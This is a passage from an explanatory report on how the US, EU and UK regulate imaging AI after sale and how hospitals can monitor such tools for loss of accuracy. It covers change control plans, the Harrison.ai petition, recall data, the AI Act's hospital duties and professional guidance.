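2. It sets out a protocol for collecting the scans, retraining the model and testing the result. The test will use 300 new scans with bleeds, and the lower 95% confidence limit for sensitivity must be above 85%. The protocol also sets limits for specificity and for performance on the original scanners.
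3. It assesses the risks of the change, such as a loss of accuracy on the original scanners, and explains how its tests would reveal them.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the tool and authorises both.
5. A year later, the manufacturer retrains the model and runs the tests. The new version finds 276 of the 300 bleeds (92%), with a lower confidence limit of about 88%. If it passes the other tests too, the manufacturer can release it without a new 510(k), after updating the labelling and documenting the change in its quality system.

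If the new version had found only 261 bleeds (87%), the lower limit would have been about 83%, and the manufacturer could not have released it under the plan. The manufacturer also could not use the plan to add skull fracture detection, because that would be a different change and need its own review.

The law lets the FDA require a PCCP to include performance requirements and a duty to notify people if the changed tool does not work as intended. These conditions apply to changes the manufacturer chooses to make, so a PCCP does not in itself oblige anyone to check whether the version already on sale has degraded. The 300 test scans may also come from hospitals quite unlike the example hospital, so a version that passes could still perform worse there.

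### Draft guidance, open questions and the ECRI contract

The FDA's most detailed advice on monitoring is in its January 2025 draft guidance on the lifecycle of AI-enabled devices. In the draft, the FDA recommends that manufacturers actively look for changes in a tool's performance, in the data it receives and in how people use it. It also advises manufacturers that rely on monitoring to control a risk to describe their monitoring plan when they apply to sell the device. The plan should explain how they will collect and analyse data, correct problems and tell users what they find.

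The draft was still not final in October 2026, when the FDA listed it among its top priorities to complete in fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency also plans to draft advice on generative AI. Even final FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, but finishing the draft could still influence what reviewers ask for in a 510(k).

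On 30 September 2025 the FDA also asked the public how people measure AI devices in real use, as Newberger (2025) notes in *Request for Comments*. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) states that the document is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. It set out six groups of questions:

- Which measures of safety, effectiveness and reliability do people use, how do they define and weight them, and over what period?
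- What tools and staff do they use for monitoring, and how do they balance expert review with automated checks?
- Where do the data come from, and how do people deal with incomplete or incompatible records?
- What triggers a closer investigation, and how do people define degradation and respond to it?
- How do clinicians' habits affect performance over time, and which designs or training help them use a tool safely?
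- What other practices, barriers and incentives matter, and how do people protect patients' privacy?

The FDA asked these basic questions after it had already authorised well over a thousand AI devices. In the same document, it acknowledged that manufacturers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed test sets, which cannot predict how a tool will behave as conditions change. It was most interested in methods that hospitals or companies already use on a large scale, which suggests that it wanted to learn from working systems before setting expectations.

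The next step was a contract with ECRI, a US nonprofit that works on healthcare safety. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on 3 December, about two weeks after its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, described it at a conference. He says in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) that ECRI is looking for hospitals to help it develop a way to evaluate AI devices over time. He gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals.

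According to Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, ECRI will form an advisory group of US hospitals, with recruitment running until March 2027, analyse more than 12 months of data from devices in use, and then publish dashboards and evaluation reports. Yesil describes the project as a nationwide system that will monitor AI in real time, while Schabacker spoke more modestly of a framework. Hospitals are unlikely to see results soon, and the contract does not give them or manufacturers a new duty to measure accuracy.

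### The Harrison.ai petition

In October 2025, while the FDA was still collecting ideas about monitoring, the Australian radiology AI company Harrison.ai petitioned the agency to let experienced manufacturers sell some new tools without a 510(k) if they monitored them after sale. The petition covered triage software and three types of software for detecting or diagnosing abnormalities.

To qualify for the exemption, a manufacturer would have needed an earlier clearance. A new triage tool would have required a clearance for triage software. For the other three types, a clearance for any one of them would have been enough, so a company with a cleared tool for marking lung nodules could have used the exemption for software that diagnosed breast cancer. According to the American College of Radiology's summary, the manufacturer would also have needed a post-market plan that included performance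 monitoring. It would have had to let users export the tool's results and sell only to sites that trained their staff. The existing special controls and quality system rule would still have applied.

Harrison.ai argued that the US system was slow and suited single-finding tools better than software that looks for many findings at once. Other suppliers agreed. In Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*, Lunit argued that repeating the 510(k) for every small update or new type of lesion added little safety at high cost. Quibim said the system had left US radiologists with narrow tools while more comprehensive ones were on sale abroad. Quibim supported the proposed exemption, provided the FDA required transparency and user training.

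The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations, strongly opposed the petition. It argued that premarket review works because it filters out algorithms that perform badly. A patient group and the RSNA, a North American radiology society, also opposed the petition. Unlike the other suppliers, RevealDx urged the FDA to reject the whole petition, partly because nobody had established how well post-market surveillance works for these products.

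The American College of Radiology had concerns about the petition but did not ask the FDA to reject it outright. Its members worried that an exemption would shift the work of checking tools to hospitals, which receive no dedicated payment for validation or monitoring. Large institutions might manage this work, but small practices would have to trust the manufacturer. If the FDA granted an exemption, the college wanted manufacturers to take part in an independent national registry and publish summaries of their monitoring plans and results. It also wanted a manufacturer's earlier clearance to be for a similar tool, so that clearance for a chest X-ray tool would not qualify a chest CT tool for the exemption.

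Under these conditions, monitoring would have depended on much more than the manufacturer's promise. The registry would have let an outside body compare results between hospitals, which no current federal rule provides for. It would also have required every participating site to keep supplying data, which is hard to reconcile with the college's own point that hospitals lack the money for this work.

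By law, a petition of this kind counts as granted if the FDA does not respond within 180 days. The agency rejected this one on 1 April 2026, about three weeks before the deadline. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, describes a 16-page response in which the FDA disputes both parts of the proposal, the reliance on past clearances and the reliance on monitoring.

The FDA said that one clearance does not show that a manufacturer can develop a different tool well. Each tool needs its own data, reference standard and understanding of the clinical task. The agency looked at every 510(k) it had cleared over several years under one product code, its label for a narrow type of device. It had put each submission on hold during review, partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results, even though many of the manufacturers already had a similar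 clearance.

In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai uses the same statistic to argue that the FDA's demands for evidence need reconsidering. The statistic does not separate tools that performed badly from studies that the FDA thought poorly designed, so it cannot settle the dispute alone. It also covers only devices that the FDA eventually cleared, under a single product code. But it shows that experienced manufacturers often submit evidence the FDA finds inadequate, which weakens the case for letting them judge their own tests.

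The FDA objected that the petition gave it no way to assess each manufacturer's monitoring plan. The agency was concerned that the manufacturer would decide what action was needed "in lieu of FDA review" (Aguilar, 2026, *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices*). A company might then choose what to measure, set a lenient limit and decide whether its tool had crossed that limit.

The petition also claimed that radiologists would readily notice changes that affected safety, by looking at the images or through routine testing. This claim mattered legally because, when the FDA decides whether to exempt a class II device, it considers, among other factors, whether users can detect such changes before they cause harm. The FDA rejected the claim, saying that an individual patient's true diagnosis may be unknown until after the tool's output has contributed to a mistake. In breast screening,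 a doctor often needs a biopsy to tell whether the tool's flag was right.

The FDA's argument is persuasive for changes in accuracy, but less so for some other changes. Radiologists probably wouldn't notice if the AI missed a few more cancers, especially if they missed the same ones themselves, but they might well notice a jump in flags like the one in Grampian.

The FDA suggested that manufacturers could use PCCPs to achieve some of what the petition sought. Harrison.ai replied that these plans do not solve its main problem, which is the evidence the FDA demands for tools that look for many findings at once. The company proposed that the FDA rely more on tests of the software alone and less on expensive studies of how radiologists perform with it. This would change the evidence required before sale, but it would not give hospitals more information about a tool after they installed it.

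### What recalls and adverse event reports show

Harrison.ai also pointed to the small number of adverse events linked to these tools. The FDA answered that manufacturers and hospitals do not document failures such as false positives as adverse events, even though these failures can put patients at risk. It added that its review before sale may partly explain the low numbers. The first Trump administration had proposed a similar exemption that relied on the FDA's adverse event database, MAUDE. The Biden administration dropped it, according to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*.

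MAUDE contains very little about the tools in Harrison.ai's petition. Babic and colleagues linked 823 cleared AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. The six product codes in the petition accounted for only two of those reports, both under a code for triage software. A microbe identification system accounted for 319 reports and a blood glucose meter for 275. Among imaging products, HeartFlow's analysis of heart CT scans had the most, with 101.

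Babic and colleagues report that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the reports, which is inconsistent with their own breakdown, where the four largest product codes account for about 82%. By either figure, a few products account for most of the reports in the database. These products are not necessarily the worst, since Babic and colleagues point out that the manufacturers may just be more diligent about reporting.

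Many reports also lack details an investigator would need. None gave the location of the event, 32% had no date and 73% did not indicate whether the person reporting was a health professional. The database recorded two deaths, both in users of the glucose meter, but according to the reports, neither death was related to the device.

Recalls are also uncommon. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all 510(k) devices. Devices without reported clinical validation had higher odds of recall (odds ratio 2.8).

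The high number of early recalls suggests that some products had faults from the start, which supports stronger testing before sale. These recalls provide little evidence about whether performance declines over the years. Many of the devices were also new, so the researchers had less time to observe late recalls.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted fewer recalled devices, 43 of 903 (4.8%). In radiology, they counted 30 of 692 (4.3%). Across all specialties, manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of those that were software alone, so some of the recalls probably concern the hardware rather than the AI. Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries. They found nothing in either for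 22 of the 43 recalled devices.

Neither kind of count can measure degradation, because both miss faults that nobody noticed and omit how many scans the tool analysed and how many patients had the disease. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls, so their count would miss a decline that a company quietly corrected in its next version.

The reporting system also deals with single events, while degradation shows up only across many cases. If the example hospital's tool fell from 90% to 85% sensitivity, it would miss about 90 bleeds a year instead of 60, but no single miss would show that anything had changed. If radiologists found the extra missed bleeds before any patient was seriously harmed, the hospital would not have to report anything.

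## What European Union and United Kingdom rules require

A manufacturer that sells an imaging tool in the European Union must collect data on its performance for as long as the tool is in use, even if nobody complains. US law imposes no such routine duty. Great Britain has had rules similar to the EU's since June 2025. None of these rules sets a minimum sensitivity or any other numerical limit. Another EU law will require hospitals to monitor the AI they use. For medical devices, that duty begins in August 2028, but a proposal now before the European Parliament could remove it before then.

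### Manufacturers' duties under EU device law

The EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has applied since 26 May 2021. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious decline in health or lead to surgery, and class III if such a decision could cause death or irreversible harm. The EU's guidance on software lists image analysis for treatment decisions in acute stroke as class III, so the example hospital's bleed tool could well be class III too.

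Tools in these classes need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices and audits their manufacturers at least once a year. Some tools with certificates under the previous law can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, according to the revision proposal published by the Council of the EU, which represents national governments. Their manufacturers must already follow the MDR's surveillance rules:

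| Manufacturer's duty | Article | Interval or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Run a surveillance system under a written plan | 83 and 84 | For the life of the device |
| Follow up clinical performance | 61 and Annex XIV | On the schedule in the plan, with a yearly update for class III |
| Write a periodic safety update report | 86 | At least every two years for class IIa, every year for classes IIb and III |
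| Report serious incidents | 87 | Within 15 days, or 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health, or 2 for a serious public health threat |
| Report safety corrections | 87 | Before making them, unless they are urgent |
| Report trends | 88 | On finding a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents |

The surveillance plan must include indicators and threshold values for judging whether the device's benefits still outweigh its risks. This is the closest EU device law comes to requiring a tolerance threshold. The manufacturer chooses both the indicators and their thresholds. A notified body can challenge these choices, but the MDR doesn't entitle a hospital to see them.

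The plan must also provide for clinical follow-up, or explain why the device doesn't need it. Clinical follow-up means collecting patient data to confirm that the device remains safe and performs as the manufacturer says. One company might compare its tool's flags with later scans at ten hospitals, which would probably reveal a five-point fall in sensitivity. Another might rely on user surveys, published papers and a registry, if its notified body agrees, but these probably wouldn't reveal such a fall.

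The periodic safety update report brings together the manufacturer's conclusions about benefits and risks, the main findings of the clinical follow-up, sales volume and an estimate of the population using the device. Manufacturers of class III devices send the report to the notified body, while those of class IIa and IIb devices keep it available for that body. They don't have to give results for each hospital, so a failure at one site might not show up in the report.

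### Incidents, trends and missing data

The MDR counts a deterioration in a device's performance as an incident. An incident is serious if it led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in health. If the example hospital were in the EU, the manufacturer might therefore have to report a missed bleed even if a radiologist happened to catch it after ten minutes, because a longer delay could have killed the patient.

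The manufacturer could also argue that no incident had occurred, since a tool with a stated sensitivity of 90% is expected to miss some bleeds. Trend reporting avoids this problem because it is based on many events together. The manufacturer must define in its plan what counts as a significant increase and over what period it will look for one.

Trend reporting works only if hospitals tell the manufacturer about the misses. Suppose 40 hospitals like the example hospital use the same bleed tool. Together they see 2,000 bleeds a month, and at 90% sensitivity the tool misses 200. If sensitivity falls to 85%, it misses 300, an increase far too large to be chance. But if hospitals report only one miss in 50, the manufacturer receives six reports a month instead of four. Even if sensitivity stayed at 90%, it would receive six or more in about one month in five by chance.

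Hugh Harvey, who runs the consultancy Hardian Health, made a similar point at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology. According to DI Europe, he said that manufacturers depend on hospitals for feedback and data on patient outcomes. He also warned that a manufacturer could lose the CE mark it needs to sell a device in the EU if it cannot show the device's continued clinical performance.

The MDR doesn't oblige hospitals to supply this information, but it requires national governments to encourage health professionals to report suspected serious incidents. Some countries, including Germany, make such reports compulsory.

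### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act will add duties for manufacturers, which it calls providers, and hospitals, which it calls deployers. A medical device that uses AI generally counts as "high-risk" under the Act if it needs a notified body's certificate, so most imaging AI will be high-risk. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes this classification as settled by the political agreement of 7 May 2026 on changes to the Act.

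Under Article 72, the manufacturer must have a plan for monitoring the system after sale and must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The manufacturer can build this monitoring into its MDR plan instead of running two systems. The Commission originally had the power to impose a standard template for the plan, but it must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

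The manufacturer will also have to state the tool's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. A hospital could compare its own results with the stated figure, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't define how far local performance may fall below that figure.

The bigger change is for hospitals. Under Article 26, a hospital must:

- use the tool according to its instructions, and assign trained people with enough authority to oversee it;
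- make sure the data it feeds into the tool are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose, as far as it controls those data;
- monitor the tool's operation on the basis of the instructions, and pass relevant information to the manufacturer;
- suspend use, and tell the manufacturer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, if it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights;
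- report any serious incident immediately, first to the manufacturer and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities;
- keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them.

How much monitoring a hospital must do depends largely on the manufacturer's instructions. The manufacturer might set a specific task, such as comparing 200 flags with final reports every quarter. If it only tells the hospital to check that the software is running, the hospital could argue that it has complied without ever measuring sensitivity.

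The duty to suspend use also leaves much to judgement, because the Act sets no detection rate below which a hospital must act. Suppose a CT software upgrade cuts the number of bleeds the tool finds from 45 in 50 to 35. A hospital that discovered this would have a strong reason to stop relying on the tool. If the number fell only to 43, the hospital could not tell from one month's figures whether the tool's performance had changed.

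Six months of logs may also be too little. The example hospital would need nearly 14 months of scans both before and after a change to have a good chance of detecting a five-point fall in sensitivity. A hospital that deleted its logs as soon as the Act allowed might lose the record of how the tool performed before the change, unless it had stored the results elsewhere.

### What applies now and what the EU postponed

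Most of these duties do not apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and set new start dates for the rules on high-risk AI. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned, to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists medical devices among these products.

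The Omnibus postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 26, so hospitals' new duties for imaging AI begin on 2 August 2028. It did not postpone Article 72, which is in a different chapter. But Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus did postpone the rule that makes a medical device high-risk, so Article 72 should have no practical effect on imaging AI before August 2028 either.

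Even then, many tools will be exempt, because the Act will not apply to a tool first sold in the EU before that date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The cutoff applies to the first unit sold of each type and model, so a hospital that bought an unchanged 2027 model in 2029 would not have to follow Article 26 for it. The same hospital could still have to keep logs and monitor operation for a newer tool.

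The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities. The Act doesn't define "public authority", so it is unclear how many publicly run hospitals this deadline covers. It is also unclear which software updates count as significant design changes. Retraining a model might well count, but correcting the user interface probably would not.

A few relevant provisions already apply, including the AI literacy rules, which according to CMS have been enforceable since 2 February 2025. The Omnibus has since weakened these rules, so hospitals and manufacturers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

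The Omnibus also lets hospitals use sensitive personal data, exceptionally and where strictly necessary, to look for bias that could harm patients. A hospital might use ethnicity records to check whether a tool misses more disease in one group than in another, if anonymised or synthetic data would not be adequate. Under this provision, it could not share the records with other parties, including the manufacturer for investigation. The provision does not require hospitals to carry out these checks.

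More changes to the Act are due before August 2028. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where manufacturers can skip requirements because device law already gives equal protection. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so the Commission cannot use it to reduce hospitals' duties under Article 26. The Commission must also issue guidelines on how to apply Article 26, but the Omnibus sets no deadline for them.

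### The proposed revision of the device rules

A separate proposal could remove those duties by moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I (quoted in CPME, 2026). The move is part of the Commission's proposal of 16 December 2025 to simplify the MDR, which followed an evaluation that found the regulation caused unnecessary costs and delays (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026).

Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B, and Articles 26 and 72 are not among them. Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD told RAPS that the Act's requirements for medical AI would in effect move into Annex I of the MDR. That annex lists what a device must do and what information must come with it. It could include rules on accuracy or logging, but it is not an obvious place for a duty on hospitals to monitor their tools.

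The EU has already made this change for machinery. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B and required the Commission to copy several of the AI Act's requirements into the machinery law, including Article 72 on monitoring by the manufacturer but not Article 26. If the EU treats medical devices the same way, manufacturers will still have to monitor AI after sale, but hospitals will lose their monitoring duty under Article 26.

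The industry association MedTech Europe says that during the Omnibus negotiations, Parliament supported fully integrating the AI requirements into device law. The Council wanted to keep parallel requirements and prevailed. MedTech Europe now regards the MDR revision as the main way to change that outcome.

The revision would also require manufacturers to update the periodic safety report for class IIb and III devices every two years instead of every year, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. A fall in performance just after one report might then not appear in a periodic report for nearly two years, although manufacturers would still have to monitor continuously and report serious incidents.

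National governments broadly support the proposed changes to surveillance. But the Council of the EU's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), describes several as cautious about the combined effect of so many simplifications. Several also backed limiting how the AI Act applies to medical devices, and some wanted to add to the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements within device law.

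CPME, which represents European doctors, would rather have more guidance and stable legislation than new frameworks. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members include companies that carry out such checks, so they have a commercial interest, but the concern is reasonable.

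The revision is not yet law. In its June report, the Council expected Parliament to vote on its position in early 2027, but Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that Parliament would vote in December. Parliament's health committee has now adopted its position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. Parliament and the Council must still agree on a final text, and until they do, hospitals should plan for August 2028.

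### Great Britain

The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, and within the UK the MDR applies only in Northern Ireland. Great Britain has its own post-market surveillance regulations, in force since 16 June 2025. These cover devices that manufacturers put on the market or into service from that date, including those with an EU CE mark.

The regulations resemble the MDR. Manufacturers must have a surveillance plan, collect data throughout the device's life and report significant trends. They must report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's device regulator, within 2, 10 or 15 days, the same deadlines as in the MDR. They must update their safety reports every year for class IIb and III devices and every two years for class IIa devices.

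Great Britain still classifies software under rules that predate the MDR and put many tools in lower classes. A tool with only the British UKCA mark may be in class I, where the manufacturer needs to update a simpler surveillance report only every three years. The manufacturer of the example hospital's bleed tool could have to report yearly in Germany but much less often in Britain.

Hospitals have a separate duty under a 2024 amendment to the rules on medical radiation, in force since 1 October 2024. They must keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation. The Royal College of Radiologists lists five items that it must contain:

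- the name of the software company;
- the brand name;
- the current software version;
- the year of the original installation;
- the year in which the current version entered clinical use.

The rule covers AI for X-rays, CT and mammography but not for MRI or ultrasound, although the Royal College suggests listing those tools too. An inventory helps a hospital find out which tools it has and whether a manufacturer's safety notice applies to the version it uses, but it does not show whether a tool is accurate.

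The five items are also not detailed enough for investigating a sudden change. If the example hospital's flag rate jumped in June and the current version dated from the same year, the hospital could not tell from these items whether the update came before or after the jump. It would need the exact date of the update and the dates of earlier versions. It would also need the scanner's software history, because a scanner upgrade can cause such a jump, as in Grampian.

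The surveillance regulations require manufacturers to report incidents. The Royal College asks hospitals to report adverse incidents to the MHRA as well, for example through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, whether or not the supplier is involved. Its definition of an adverse incident includes events that almost caused an injury or that affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment, so the bleed that a radiologist happened to catch after ten minutes would qualify.

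In England, the NHS standard DCB0160 also requires hospitals to manage the clinical risks of the IT systems they deploy. A hospital could use this process to record the risk of missed bleeds and decide how to control it, but the standard does not set a minimum sensitivity.

Further changes may follow from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the UK government. Its call for evidence received 761 responses, and 73% of respondents did not think the current framework was sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such a call are likely to have strong views, so the percentage is weak evidence of opinion across the health service.

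The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. It argued that existing regulation suits products that change little and are easy to assess once, while AI products may change quickly and perform differently from place to place, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. It recommended rolling out new tools in stages with continuous monitoring, and giving the MHRA stronger enforcement powers, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). It also called for public access to safety information, as the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* notes.

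If a tool performs poorly from the outset, a staged rollout might reveal the fault at the first few hospitals before others install it. Publicly available safety information could help hospitals learn of problems elsewhere. But the recommendations are not yet binding. A cross-government response will follow separately, according to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026).

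### Who must do what

The table compares the main duties in December 2026. The AI Act duties in the third column depend on the MDR revision and will not cover most tools already on sale.

| Who | Main duties now | Duties from 2 August 2028 | Numerical performance limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU manufacturer | Monitor performance under a plan; write safety reports every one or two years; report serious incidents and trends | Monitor the AI system under Article 72 | None in law, but the manufacturer must set its own threshold values |
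| EU hospital | Support staff's AI literacy; report incidents where national law requires it | Monitor operation, keep logs for at least six months and suspend use if there may be a risk | None |
| British manufacturer | Monitor performance under a plan; write regular safety reports; report serious incidents and trends | No change scheduled | None in law |
| British hospital | Keep an inventory of software that interprets X-ray, CT and other ionising-radiation images; in England, manage the clinical risks of IT systems | No change scheduled | None |
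| US manufacturer | Handle complaints; report deaths, serious injuries, certain malfunctions and safety corrections | No change scheduled | None for routine monitoring; a predetermined change control plan sets limits for planned changes |
| US hospital | Report deaths and serious injuries | No change scheduled | None |

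## Assigning the work of monitoring

No law sets the accuracy an imaging tool must reach, so someone at the hospital has to decide what to check, how often, and what to do about a bad result. Many hospitals have not given anyone that job. Professional bodies in the UK and the US published detailed, voluntary advice in 2026, and they agree on the basic steps, which are to list the tools, put someone in charge and question the supplier closely. A hospital can pass some of the work to suppliers, platform companies or a national registry, but they learn what eventually happened to a patient only if the hospital tells them.

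### How many hospitals monitor their tools

The best figures for imaging date from May to August 2022, when 491 US hospital leaders, radiologists, IT staff and others answered a survey described in the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025). Of these, 44% said they used imaging AI on patients. Among hospitals with FDA-cleared tools, 26% had tested all of them on sample images from their own patients, 18% had tested some, 21% had tested none, and 24% were not sure.

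Of the hospitals, 31% said they monitored their tools at set intervals, 34% "periodically or as issues arose" and 23% not at all. The second answer could cover both hospitals that audit their tools every year and those that wait for a complaint, so the share with a regular routine could be anywhere from 31% to 65%. Most of these hospitals (82%) had only one or two cleared products, and practice has probably changed a good deal since.

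Interviews from 2024 suggest that monitoring was at an early stage. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) reports interviews with 16 radiologists in Europe and the US. Ten were not yet monitoring, mostly because their projects were still in early testing. The researchers had picked people with experience of AI or an interest in it, so radiologists in general were probably doing less. The usual method among interviewees was to compare the tool's past results with radiologists' reports by hand. The paper also cites a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

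Surveys of other predictive models give higher figures. Most of these models use health records, for example to estimate which inpatients are likely to deteriorate. In a 2023 survey, 61% of US hospitals with such models had evaluated their accuracy on local data and 44% had checked them for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. These percentages should not be applied to imaging, because they come from a different year and a different question, and a hospital that tested a model only once, before installing it, could count as having evaluated it.

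### First steps for a hospital

The work starts with a list of every tool in use. The five items that British law requires include only the year of installation. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), recommends a much fuller record. It includes the deployment date, the exact version, the intended patients, the rules that decide which scans reach the tool, and the results of local testing. Neither list includes the scanner's software history, but the Grampian upgrade is a good reason to keep one. An entry for the example hospital's bleed tool might look like this:

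| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | 3.1 from 4 March 2025; 3.2 from 9 June 2026 |
| Intended patients | Adults; the hospital does not scan children |
| Scans it should receive | All head CTs from scanners A, B and C |
| Operating point | 0.40 since installation |
| Scanner changes | New software on scanner B, 2 June 2026 |
| Person responsible | Lead radiologist for AI, with a medical physicist as deputy |
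| Who can switch it off | Lead, deputy or on-call consultant |

If the flag rate jumped in mid-June on scanner B alone, staff would suspect the scanner software. If it jumped on all three scanners, they would suspect the new version of the tool.

The hospital also needs to put someone in charge of monitoring. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends naming one person, who reports regularly to the clinical director. The American College of Radiology recommends a governance group that includes at least one imaging physician and draws on people from IT, medical physics, compliance and other departments. Anyone who requests a tool should step aside from the group's decision on it, and suppliers should take no part in decisions about their own products. A hospital can easily have both a group and a named person. The group can approve tools and set limits, while the named person checks the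 figures each month, so that nobody assumes a colleague has done it.

The person assigned to monitoring needs paid time for it. One radiologist told Chow and colleagues about doing the work voluntarily, without pay or recognition of the hours. Several interviewees also wanted medical physicists involved, since they already check that scanners work safely.

The next task is to settle terms with the supplier. A hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, so that is the time to ask for:

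- notice before each new version, with notes on what has changed;
- a record of every result, including scans the tool rejected and why;
- the tool's scores as well as its flags, where regulation allows;
- a copy or summary of the supplier's post-market surveillance plan;
- a clear statement of who retests the tool after an update to it or to the scanners;
- a way to report errors, and news of incidents at other hospitals.

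The first three items draw on the American College of Radiology's advice to manufacturers, and the others draw on the Royal College's list of questions for suppliers. A hospital needs the scores to work out how a different operating point would have performed. If it has no record of rejected scans, it may not notice that the tool is failing to process one scanner's images.

Suppliers vary in how much they help. A US radiologist in the interview study said the supplier had offered no suggestions for monitoring and no way to give feedback. Sharing data with suppliers can also be slow, because a supplier needs the hospital's approval to check its tool against patient records. One interviewee said the biggest challenge in setting up monitoring was agreeing on what data to share.

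Finally, the hospital should decide who can switch the tool off. The American College of Radiology recommends settling this in advance and considering specific rules for stopping, for example if staff keep overriding the tool's results for children. The Royal College mentions temporary suspension as a possible response to a problem but does not say who should order it. If the bleed tool starts flagging half of all scans overnight, the on-call consultant should be able to switch it off without waiting for a committee. Staff also need to know how to work without the tool. At the example hospital, radiographers might go back to phoning the radiologist about any scan that looks urgent.

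### What the professional bodies recommend

The Royal College of Radiologists set out four steps in its March 2026 guidance: make an inventory, define what to monitor, set up data collection, and act when problems arise. For the second step, it divides monitoring into people, process and product:

- **People:** do staff use the tool as intended? They did not in the College's example of the child with a brain bleed, where the radiographer relied on a tool that covered only adults.
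- **Process:** does the tool receive all the right scans and return results promptly? A renamed scan type that stops images reaching the tool is a process failure.
- **Product:** does the tool detect what it should? The jump in recalls in Grampian was a product failure.

An audit of accuracy alone would cover only the third.

The College recommends auditing the tool's results against a reference standard where possible and tracking how often it disagrees with radiologists. Hospitals should also compare results between scanners, look for repeated types of error and watch for changes in follow-up scans and referrals. The College lets each hospital decide how often to check and how many cases to sample, but advises more checking for tools that could do more harm. When performance changes, the hospital should contact the supplier, discuss the errors at its learning meetings and share its findings.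 The College runs a voluntary registry that helps hospitals find others with the same tool, but as of 2025 it did not record how the tools performed.

The American College of Radiology announced that its Council approved the practice parameter at the 2026 annual meeting. Practice parameters normally take effect on 1 October of the year they are approved. The text submitted to the Council is more demanding than the British guidance in some respects. It recommends continuous monitoring, with periodic reports on accuracy, calibration, drift, performance in different patient groups and whether the right scans reach the tool. It also recommends that practices log each time a radiologist accepts, rejects or overrides a result, and compare their tools' performance with data from a registry. It covers generative AI that the FDA does not regulate, whereas the Royal College's guidance excludes tools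 based on large language models.

The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published broader guidance in September 2025. It covers all AI in healthcare under seven headings, including governance, assessment of risk and bias, continuing quality monitoring and voluntary reporting of safety events. It is of limited help to a radiology department choosing what to measure, because the same advice has to suit both scheduling software and cancer detection.

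None of these documents is legally binding, although the Royal College's inventory step is based on a binding regulation. The Joint Commission's guidance is not a condition of accreditation, but the organisation could make it one. The practice parameter's preamble states that the parameter should not be used to establish a legal standard of care. The preamble also cites a 2003 Arizona case in which a concurring opinion described published medical guidelines as useful for deciding what care a patient was owed. A hospital that ignored the advice and then failed to notice that a tool was failing might have to explain in court why it ignored the advice.

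### How the Assess-AI registry works

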